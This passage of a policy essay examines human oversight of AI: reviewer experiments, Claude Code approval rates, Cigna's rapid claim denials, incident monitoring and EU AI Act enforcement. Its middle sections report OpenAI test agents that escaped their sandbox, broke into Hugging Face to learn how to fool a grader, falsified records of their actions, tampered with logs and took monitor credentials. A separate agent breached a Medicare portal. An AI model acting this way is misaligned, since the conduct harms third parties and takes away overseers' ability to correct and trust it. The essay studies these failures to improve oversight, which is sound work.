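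Some reviewers fail to correct a system's errors because their employer makes it hard to do so. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment offices used a program that sorted job seekers into three categories to determine how much help they got. Client advisers could override it, but according to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides for fear of scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent automated debt notices to welfare claimants, staff were supposed to check the notices, but management set targets that rewarded the number sent out.

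People probably cannot do what human oversight policies ask of them, according to a survey of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The survey also concluded that such policies can make matters worse, because the promise of a human check helps agencies justify using a faulty algorithm. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) finds that human oversight is still popular and appears throughout current American plans for AI in government, from the White House's policy framework to state legislation.

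### Experiments on professional reviewers

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people would stop an AI system from discriminating. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game that tested whether they would repay money. The professionals' pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done.

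One group decided without recommendations. A second saw recommendations from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality. A third saw recommendations from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told the third group that relying on the program might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic program as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither closely. Even when the program graded one applicant clearly higher than the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by following the program every time.

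The weak influence still changed who got chosen. Professionals deciding alone somewhat favoured women. Those using the fair program showed no such preference, and those using the generic program discriminated against women. The generic program also led to discrimination against Italians, while the fair one did not remove bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe the general pattern as algorithm aversion, the opposite of automation bias. Article 14 doesn't address this pattern, because it warns only about relying on a system too much. The experiment also casts doubt on awareness as a safeguard, since the warning was not enough. It can't show that the warning was useless, though, because no group used the generic program without one.

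This was an online exercise for a few euros, and a real employer has more at stake. But follow-up interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that real workplaces may not be better. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted clearer advice on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

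Over-reliance appears more clearly in medicine. The EDPS reports a 2023 study in *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with an AI system that suggested a standard category for each. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell significantly among radiologists at every level of experience. Explanations do not reliably help. In a 2021 experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations reduced accuracy when they came with simple, easily understood explanations.

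The two sets of results are compatible. A recruiter has firm opinions about applicants and may enjoy overruling a machine, while a radiologist facing an ambiguous image has more reason to defer. An organisation therefore has to measure which way its reviewers err rather than assume it.

### Approving what a coding agent does

The largest test with planted errors comes from Anthropic. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can ask the user's permission before it runs a command. According to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. The figure was 93% in an earlier Anthropic engineering article. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

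To find out whether people were reading the requests, the company had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid professional testers to work on coding tasks. The testers knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what the test was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving the request had no effect.

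The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The testers caught only six commands that the check missed, so adding a person after the check would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. The other 110 would have got past both. Two safeguards may add little to each other if they mostly catch the same errors.

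The company had an interest in the result, which it used to justify making auto mode the default for many customers in August 2026. The testers were not working on their own code, which they might have guarded more carefully. The article does not report how often the check blocked harmless commands in the experiment.

Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The difference is in the same direction but is weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and may have based that choice on the work they were doing.

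Many users had already given up on approving every command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off.

As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving an agent's actions towards supervising it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, reporting on an earlier Anthropic study, says new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. Brightmoor (2026), in *The Data Is In, and It's Weird*, puts the figure at over 40% for experienced users, who also interrupted the agent at a rate of around 9%, compared with 5% for beginners. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* suggests that experienced users interrupt when something looks unusual.

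That may be a sensible use of attention, but the figures don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments. The Decoder considers the increase small. Experienced users may also set the agent harder tasks, which would give them more reason to interrupt.

### When a reviewer adds as many errors as they remove

Reviewers can also introduce errors by overturning correct decisions. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and 50 are wrong. A reviewer who checks all 1,000 corrects 40% of the wrong decisions, which removes 20 errors, but also overturns 2% of the 950 correct ones, which adds 19. The review therefore reduces the number of wrong decisions only from 50 to 49.

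Review reduces the number of errors only if:

share of wrong decisions corrected × number wrong > share of right decisions overturned × number right

A reviewer who corrects 40% of 50 wrong decisions introduces more errors than they fix if they overturn more than about 2.1% of the right ones. The table shows some variations, rounded to whole decisions.

| Arrangement | Wrong before review | Corrected | Newly wrong | Wrong after review |
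|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer approves everything | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Reviewer corrects 40%, overturns 2% of right decisions | 50 | 20 | 19 | 49 |
| Same, but overturns only 0.5% of right decisions | 50 | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Same reviewer as in the second row, better system | 20 | 8 | 20 | 32 |
| Same reviewer, sees only 100 doubtful cases that include 30 of the errors | 50 | 12 | 1 | 39 |

In the fourth row, the supplier has improved the system and the reviewer now makes its results worse. A reviewer who helped when a company first installed a system may therefore do harm later without working any differently. In the last row, the reviewer checks only doubtful cases, which takes a tenth of the work and leaves ten fewer errors than checking everything, but someone has to find a reliable way to identify those cases.

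If a system decides who gets emergency housing, wrongly refusing a family is worse than wrongly accepting one. A reviewer who checks only refusals, and can overturn them, may therefore be worth having even if the total number of errors stays the same.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before a health insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In March 2023, the news organization ProPublica reported that, according to company documents, doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months using a system that let them do so without opening the patient's file. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim.

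At that speed, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours.

The system, called PxDx (for "procedure to diagnosis"), compares the treatment on a claim with the patient's diagnosis. Patients sued, alleging that doctors rubber-stamped its denials in batches. In the parties' *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), Cigna called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no figure of its own. It said PxDx speeds up the approval of valid claims and sends those that don't meet Cigna's coverage policies to a doctor, who sees the procedure, the diagnosis code, the relevant policy and other basic information. Cigna said the doctor can work efficiently because the policies already reflect the medical literature, and that its doctors can reverse a denial on appeal if they receive evidence that the treatment was necessary.

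Cigna's argument has some force. If a plan doesn't cover a test for a given diagnosis, a doctor may need very little time to confirm that. But then the computer's rule has made the decision, and the doctor's signature adds almost no protection. A doctor who doesn't open the file can't notice that this patient needed the test for another reason. An appeal could correct the mistake, but only for patients who file one.

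The court has not decided whether the doctors' reviews were adequate. In March 2025 it dismissed the patients' main claim, for benefits under their plans, but allowed claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition to continue. According to a *Joint Stipulation* (2026), one of the three remaining plaintiffs withdrew on 12 August 2026. Later that month, the parties were still questioning witnesses. In their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), they proposed a deadline of 29 October for the plaintiffs to ask to represent other patients. The court had set the trial for November 2027.

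### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist M. C. Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest person similarly protects the system and the company behind it.

The usual example is a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, when one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road at night. The car had a safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and could brake or steer at any time. But according to the EDPS, investigators found that she had been watching a television show on her phone.

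The NTSB, which investigated, also found fault with Uber. Uber had disabled the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. It had programmed that software to wait one second after detecting an emergency before braking, in case the alarm was false. Some months earlier, Uber had also reduced the crew in its test cars from two people to one, and it did too little to check that the remaining person was paying attention.

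In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. The driver was charged with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

Tempe only partly fits Elish's idea, because the driver could brake. Uber didn't make her look at her phone, and the investigators named her inattention as the probable cause. But Uber had given her a job that people are known to do badly, watching a machine that almost always works and reacting within seconds when it doesn't. It had also removed safeguards that would have mattered when she failed. The driver received all the criminal punishment, though Uber had the power to restore the automatic braking, change the software or put a second person in the car.

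A firm can create a moral crumple zone in an office too. If the retailer tells its recruiter to approve 400 rankings before lunch and one turns out to be discriminatory, the records will list the recruiter as the person who approved it.

### Where human review helps

Human review can still be useful because people can know things that a system doesn't, such as that an applicant's odd employment history reflects years of caring for a parent. They can also recognise a situation that no designer thought of. For example, the EDPS says a system should pass a welfare claim to a person, instead of deciding it, when the claim involves undocumented hardship or conflicting income records.

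Some evidence suggests that people and AI can do better together. In a study of recruitment, lists of candidates compiled by people were fairer by gender than those compiled by an AI system, and lists compiled by both were the fairest. It helped if recruiters looked at the recommended candidates first and then searched for more themselves, instead of only accepting or rejecting the recommendations.

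Claude Code's users also behave differently when the question is worth their attention. They reject only 3% of requests to run a command but, according to Anthropic, 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work. The two figures don't measure the same skill, because rejecting a plan often just means wanting something different. But plans come up less often, and users know what they want from a plan, while a single command may mean little to them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

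To review cases well, people need a manageable number of them, enough time for each, and information beyond what the system used. They also need to be able to disagree with the system without risking their careers, and to find out how their decisions turned out so they can learn from their mistakes. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of its experiment, recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

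Some tasks will never meet these conditions. No one can usefully approve thousands of chat answers an hour or stop a payment that clears in milliseconds. For these tasks, a filter or a limit on the system's permissions is the better safeguard, with people setting the rules and checking samples afterwards.

### Testing reviewers with planted errors

Langer and colleagues contrast two ways of assessing whether human oversight meets legal requirements. An auditor can use a checklist to establish whether the reviewer has had training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. Researchers can instead run an empirical test, in which reviewers work with the system for a set time and the researchers record whether the reviewers notice bad outputs, intervene when they should and override correctly.

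A checklist is easy to use and will catch a company that has no stop button at all. But the arrangements in this section would have scored quite well on one, because Claude Code's users could refuse any command, Cigna's reviewers were qualified doctors, and Uber's driver had a brake pedal. Only testing how these people performed would have shown whether they were likely to use their power to intervene.

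Empirical tests need people who know how to run experiments, and a result from one workplace may not hold in another. It is also unclear how often to repeat them, for example after a software update or a change of staff. For some duties, such as preventing unfairness, experts don't agree on what counts as an error. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, using an empirical test where the checklist leaves doubt. They also warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

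For a fairly simple planted-error test, the retailer could add invented applications with known ranking errors to the recruiter's normal work and make sure no decision on them takes effect. The errors should be about as rare as real ones, because people search harder when they expect to find something. The recruiter shouldn't know which day the test is on.

A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often a reviewer catches errors. If they catch 20 of 50 planted errors, their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 54%. The test must also include cases the system got right, to measure how often the reviewer wrongly overturns them. A reviewer who overturns 2% of correct decisions would probably overturn only one in a sample of 50, so a useful estimate takes several hundred such cases.

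An assessor with a day to spend could start with these questions:

- How many cases does each reviewer handle in an hour, and how long do they spend on the ones they approve?
- What does the reviewer know about a case that the system doesn't?
- If the reviewer does nothing, does the action wait or go ahead?
- How often does each reviewer override the system, and how many of those overrides turned out to be right?
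- What happened to the last person who overrode it and was wrong?
- When did somebody last plant an error, and who caught it?
- Does the stop button leave the system in a safe state, and has this reviewer ever pressed it?
- Who looks for patterns in the overrides, and can that person get the system changed?
- If a bad decision gets through, whose name is on it, and could that person have caught it in the time they had?

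## What monitoring can detect and what it can enforce

A firm that says it monitors its AI system may mean that it records what the system does, that it can alert somebody when something looks wrong, or that it can block an action or stop the system. Different people are often responsible for these functions, sometimes in different firms. A firm can store every word its assistant writes and still have nobody who reads the records or has permission to act on them.

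### Recording, raising an alarm and intervening

In the drain case, the software firm's servers probably log every conversation, so the advice to mix bleach and descaler would be in the log within a second. It would go unnoticed until somebody looked for it.

Automated runtime checks examine requests, answers or actions while the system is working. Some block whatever breaks the rules, as Claude Code's auto mode does, and need no human response. Others send an alert, and its value depends on who is on duty to respond. If a company runs 50,000 agent sessions a day and its check wrongly flags 0.5% of them, staff will have 250 false alarms to review. At 15 minutes each, that takes about 62 hours of staff time every day. The company will be tempted to make the check less sensitive, but it would then miss some real problems.

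Incident reports come from people, including users, victims and staff. Percy and d'Avila Garcez consider them essential because pre-release tests miss so much. They cite the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which describes an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests and how they behave in real use. Users, campaign groups and firms further down the supply chain often see a failure first, but the developer usually has the most direct control and can react fastest, so a report has to reach those who can act on it to be useful.

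An outside audit examines a past period in more depth. The auditor can discover what the firm missed or chose not to disclose, but can rarely order a change. Reed and colleagues argue that supervision after the event no longer manages risk once AI systems act on their own.

| Method | Main function | Who receives the signal | Can they act on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | Recording | Nobody, until a person or program reads them | Only on the parts of the system they control |
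| Runtime check that sends alerts | Alarm | Staff on duty at the firm running the check | Yes, if they have the authority to stop the system |
| Runtime check that blocks | Intervention | The system, and sometimes its user | The check has already stopped that action, but the cause remains |
| Incident report | Alarm | Whichever firm or authority the reporter contacts | Often they can only pass it on |
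| Outside audit | Recording, and a late alarm | The audited firm, and sometimes the public | The firm can; the auditor usually cannot |

### What a record must hold

Suppose that an applicant rejected with the help of the retailer's recruitment program asks for an explanation. To reconstruct the decision, somebody needs a record of:

- the exact version of the model, since the supplier may have replaced it;
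- the instructions and settings, including the score below which the program rejected people;
- the inputs, including any documents the program looked up;
- the output, and anything other software did to it before the recruiter saw it;
- for an agent, each call it made to another program, with the time and the result;
- any human approval, with the name of the person and what they had in front of them.

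According to Piernot in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, written with Ana Jankov, firms often log only an AI service's inputs and outputs. Without a history of versions and changes, it can be impossible to tell which configuration produced a disputed result. Even an unchanged model may behave differently over time because its inputs and the software around it change.

The retailer has to answer the applicant, but it may have only the CV and the result. The software firm has the instructions and the rejection threshold, and the AI company knows which version of the model was running. The retailer may have no right to any of this information unless its contracts grant one. Asking the model to explain itself afterwards can't replace that information. Reed and colleagues warn that the model's explanation will be plausible but have no necessary connection to the truth.

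The AI Act helps only partly. Article 12 will require high-risk systems to record events automatically, but it sets minimum contents for those records only for systems that identify people remotely by their physical features. A recruitment program could therefore produce a log that satisfies the article but omits something the retailer needs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the site that distributes AI models and datasets. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards it applies to its products, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

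OpenAI had several warnings. Its technical report on the incident says that in late May one of the company's teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were exchanging messages through an internal software store. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

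| Date in 2026 (UTC) | Signal | Who received it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Alert about scanning inside OpenAI's network | OpenAI's on-call staff | Investigated and let the run continue |
| 5 July | Alert after the software store crashed | OpenAI's incident responders | Rebuilt the store; tests resumed on 7 July |
| Week of 13 July | Signs of an intrusion | Hugging Face | Closed the flaws, cancelled stolen credentials, rebuilt machines |
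| 16 July | Hugging Face's public disclosure | Everyone, including OpenAI | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Alert about unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | OpenAI's security staff | Began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | Stolen credentials that both firms recognised | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI blocked the test completely |

The main attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face noticed it first, when its detection software, which uses a language model to sort real signals from noise, flagged the break-in. The company could protect its own machines but could not stop the agents, because it did not know whose they were. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that the company did not know which model was behind the attack. Hugging Face reported the matter to the police. OpenAI came forward five days after the disclosure,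 according to The Record.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time, but it did not know they were attacking another company. The alert on 19 July was about an attack by agents on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI discovered the connection the next day, when it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials.

The runs on 19 July continued for five hours and 34 minutes after the alert. In that time, the agents read 956 stored passwords, keys and other secrets, took control of a machine outside their test environment, and created an administrator account for themselves.

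The 27 June alert is more instructive because the tool detected the activity and staff correctly identified the test and the message board. The failure was the decision not to end the run. Ending it would not by itself have prevented the new runs that began on 7 July, but it might have led someone to ask why the agents were talking to each other. According to OpenAI, in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand the significance of the messages.

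OpenAI used to let a doubtful run continue unless somebody made a case for stopping it, but it has since changed this practice. It now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and the most serious alerts page somebody at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI is also building a way to end a test automatically if nobody responds.

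On 11 July, the agents first extracted internal data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38, posted stolen credentials to the message board at 05:04, and first ran commands on Hugging Face's machines at 16:07. If an alarm had sounded at 04:38 and OpenAI had stopped every run an hour later, the shutdown would have come too late to keep the agents from posting the first credentials, but more than ten hours before the deeper intrusion at 16:07.

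OpenAI says its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly. But the company judged the system against an incident it had already studied, and the next one may look different.

### What outsiders could establish afterwards

Hugging Face could reconstruct its side of the attack from more than 17,000 logged events. It first tried to analyse them with leading hosted models, but the suppliers' safety filters blocked the requests because the filters couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. The company then ran an open-weight model on its own computers instead.

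Investigating the agents themselves required OpenAI's cooperation. OpenAI invited METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the investigators learned in six days at the company's offices. They had about 1.2 million entries from the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work and reasoning. METR and Redwood took no payment, though OpenAI supplied about $400,000 of free computing for the analysis.

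Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated grader worked so that they could fool it. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and they believed that the grader would check their methods. This was a correction to the usual account, given in OpenAI's report, that the agents were looking online for solutions to their tasks. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the motive for the attack.

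The records were good, but the transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent had falsified part of the record of its actions. The known cases were small experiments and easy to spot. OpenAI reports that none of the falsification attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors read. Either those logs are separate from the transcripts the investigators saw, or OpenAI missed these cases.

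OpenAI's published account omits the prompt the researchers gave the agents, as Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. According to Wijk and colleagues, who describe the prompt without reproducing it, the researchers told each agent to use only one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail.

OpenAI set the investigation's scope and could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text. The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the agents. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%, to read the transcripts. It made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was assessing, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled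 them.

For anyone interested in correction, the most serious limit was the scope of the outsiders' questions, which excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The outsiders could therefore explain in detail why the agents attacked, but not why staff had let a run continue on 27 June or whether the new alarm rules would work.

METR wants such investigations to become routine. According to The Decoder, it proposes that AI companies systematically log their agents' misbehaviour and have the worst cases examined in depth, ideally by independent researchers. That would be better than one company inviting outsiders on its own terms. But METR had no power to order OpenAI to change anything, and a routine investigator would need either that power or a regulator that reads its reports.

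### The Medicare portal

At about the time of the June alert, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards and had been researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on documents tabled in parliament. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patients' records or personal information.

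OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. In August, after the Hugging Face incident, it reviewed past activity and found it. It did not tell Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, until 10 September, when it emailed an inbox meant for public tip-offs.

| Stage | Time taken | Who could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | Up to 54 days | OpenAI |
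| From that record to the email | At least 29 days | OpenAI |
| From the email to somebody reading it | About 36 hours | Services Australia, or OpenAI by telephoning |
| From reading it to confirming the flaw | 4 days | Services Australia |

The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI said it wanted to finish investigating and give the agencies a detailed account (quoted in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June*). It accepts that it should have shared its early findings sooner.

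The second delay is the hardest to defend. OpenAI could stop its own agent, but only Services Australia could repair the portal. Until the agency knew about the flaw, anyone else who found it could have used it. OpenAI had shown in July that it could give a warning quickly. On 5 July it discovered that agents had exploited a flaw in its software store, and it told the store's maker, JFrog, the next day. A first warning needs only enough detail for the recipient to start work.

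### A monitor that the system can alter

An alarm also works only if the system doesn't tamper with it or its records. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied expressed a clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts. Several realised that they could edit or delete the logs in their test environments, but correctly concluded that the real record was kept elsewhere. Some tried to change the logs anyway, in case it helped.

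On 19 July, agents read secrets that included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alert. If an agent can turn down its own monitor, the monitor works only while the agent leaves it on, so it is not independent of the system it monitors.

OpenAI's technical report recommends several independent, overlapping controls, including some to protect the controls themselves. In practice, a separate system should write the logs, using credentials that the agent cannot reach, and nobody should be able to edit entries afterwards. If the monitor stops responding, the agent should stop. Changing the monitor's settings should require a second person's approval. A drill can test all this by switching off the monitor on a contained copy and timing how long it takes someone to notice.

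A monitor with separate credentials may still share the agent's blind spots if both are built on the same model. The leniency that Wijk and colleagues saw in GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that this is a practical problem.

Even a well-protected monitor depends on evidence, and at present the most useful evidence is often the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. Investigators could establish the July agents' motive because the agents wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the grader. The agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, although a grader with the full transcript could have read that too.

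OpenAI's plan to prevent a repeat of what happened in July relies heavily on reading the models' reasoning, so it would work much less well against a model that left its intentions out of that reasoning. Limits on what an agent can access work whatever the agent is thinking, as long as it can't get around them.

### Evidence against whoever collects it

Firms also have a reason not to look for problems in their systems. A log that helps an engineer find a fault can also help a claimant prove it, and a firm that learns of a risk may be obliged to act on it. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it searched billions of past agent runs, and a company that had never searched would have had nothing to report to the Australian government.

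An invented example shows how strong the incentive against monitoring can be. A firm's system causes ten incidents a year, and each one that becomes known costs the firm €100,000. Without monitoring, outsiders discover one of the ten, so the firm pays €100,000. With good monitoring, the firm prevents six and has to disclose the other four, which costs it €400,000. Monitoring reduces the harm by 60% but quadruples the firm's bill, even before the cost of the monitoring.

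By the same calculation, monitoring becomes the cheaper choice for the firm if an incident it reports itself costs less than €25,000, if one it failed to report costs more than €400,000, or if outsiders discover more than four in ten incidents without its help. Outside discovery was a real prospect in the Hugging Face case, where the victim had good detection and announced the attack before OpenAI knew of it. Services Australia, by contrast, learned of its breach from OpenAI.

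Legal reporting duties aim to deter firms from staying silent about incidents. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident within 15 days of becoming aware of it, and sooner in the gravest cases. If a similar deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI's report would have been due by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email. But the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the breach would not have counted. Because the deadline runs from when a firm becomes aware of an incident, a firm can avoid having to report incidents by not looking for them. A reporting duty therefore needs a monitoring duty alongside it. Article 72 of the Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their high-risk systems perform in use.

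The definition of an incident can leave gaps too. California's law on the most capable models, SB 53, also gives developers 15 days to report "critical safety incidents", but these mostly involve death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the breach of a statistics portal probably doesn't qualify. Australia's information regulator, the OAIC (2025), had proposed a register of adverse incidents involving the government's own use of AI, which might not have covered the Medicare breach either because the agent wasn't the government's.

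Regulators can also encourage reporting by reducing the penalties for those who report. American aviation has done this for decades. Pilots can send confidential reports of their mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally doesn't penalise an unintentional violation that a pilot reported within ten days. The protection excludes accidents and crimes. A similar rule for AI firms could reduce fines for prompt reports without limiting victims' right to compensation. A firm might report a fault early to get the reduction and then delay the repair, so the reduction should also depend on the repair.

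Employees need their own protection, because the person who sees an alert is rarely the one who would gain from hiding it. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against safety staff who report a serious danger to the authorities. A rule that settles the decision in advance also protects employees. Without such a rule, an engineer who halts an expensive test on a hunch may have to defend that choice to annoyed colleagues. Under OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, engineers instead have to explain why they let a doubtful test continue.

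## How regulators and courts get a system changed

A regulator that learns of a dangerous AI system usually has to make someone else rewrite the prompt, retrain the model or switch the system off. An official order therefore corrects a system only if it reaches a party that controls the behaviour in question.

In the drain case, suppose a consumer regulator orders the retailer to stop its assistant from recommending dangerous mixtures. The retailer could comply only by taking the assistant down. If the regulator wants the assistant to stay online but give safe advice, it has to order the software firm to add a filter. An order to the AI company could also protect other shops' customers. But the regulator would first need evidence that the fault lies in the model, and legal power over a company that may be on another continent.

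### From a question to a deletion order

Authorities have eight main tools, which the table lists from the weakest to the strongest.

| Tool | What it changes in the system | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|---|
| Information request | Nothing directly | A firm that keeps records, and officials who can interpret them |
| Evaluation | Nothing directly | Deep access to the model, and people with the skill to test it |
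| Required mitigation | A filter, a limit, the training or a procedure | A correct diagnosis, a firm that controls that point, and a test afterwards |
| Restriction | Who can use the system, where or for what | A supplier that can tell users, places or uses apart |
| Withdrawal or recall | The whole product | A supplier that can reach the copies in use |
| Fine | Nothing directly | Proof of a breach, and a firm whose money the authority can reach |
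| Court injunction | Whatever the judge specifies | Evidence, and terms precise enough for someone to check |
| Deletion of a model | The model itself | A legal ground for destroying it, and no copies elsewhere |

The ranking is by legal force, but a more forceful tool doesn't always fix a system better. A company can pay a fine and leave its system unchanged. Deleting GPT-4o would have stopped the teddy bear Kumma from using it to talk about knives, but it would also have broken every other product that used the model. To correct a single behaviour, an authority usually does best to require a specific mitigation and threaten a stronger measure if the company doesn't comply.

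### The EU AI Office's powers

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. The Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases where talks are not enough.

*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand a developer's documentation and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complies with the Act. *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk.

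The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials who are evaluating a model ask for its weights, the infrastructure that hosts it and every level of access the developer's own employees have. They can also make the company turn off logging that would reveal what they tested. By contrast, METR's investigators, who were at OpenAI by invitation, couldn't run the research model behind most of the agents they were studying.

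Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer comply with its basic duties, mitigate a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses can face a fine.

The article sets a more specific condition for mitigation than for withdrawal. The Commission can request mitigation only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, while withdrawal need only be necessary and appropriate. A court would probably still expect stronger reasons for taking a model off the market than for adding a safeguard to it.

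A developer can also offer its own fix during talks, and the Commission can make that commitment binding. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this with EU competition law, where companies offer changes to end an investigation. This is attractive for AI because the developer knows better than any official which change is likely to work. However, the developer may offer something too vague for the Commission to check, such as a promise to "strengthen monitoring". The Commission could check a more specific promise, such as pausing any suspicious test within an hour.

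*Article 101* allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, and €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The same limit applies whether the company broke a substantive rule, ignored a request for information, refused access or failed to carry out a measure. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% for some of these failures, but the article doesn't contain one. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

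Before fining a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the end of the conduct to impose the fine, and each formal step in an investigation restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years.

The Commission can act much faster in an emergency. If it sees a risk of serious damage and, on first examination, a breach of the Act, it can order interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It can also reopen a closed case if the agreed measures do not work, which matters because a first repair often fails.

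All these powers work through the developer, so even a recall wouldn't reach the copies of an open-weight model that other firms had already downloaded.

### The first four months

The unit of the European Commission's AI Office that evaluates models had only 36 staff when the office's powers took effect, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In June, 40 people across the whole office worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The think tank Pour Demain recommended that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030 (cited in Christoph).

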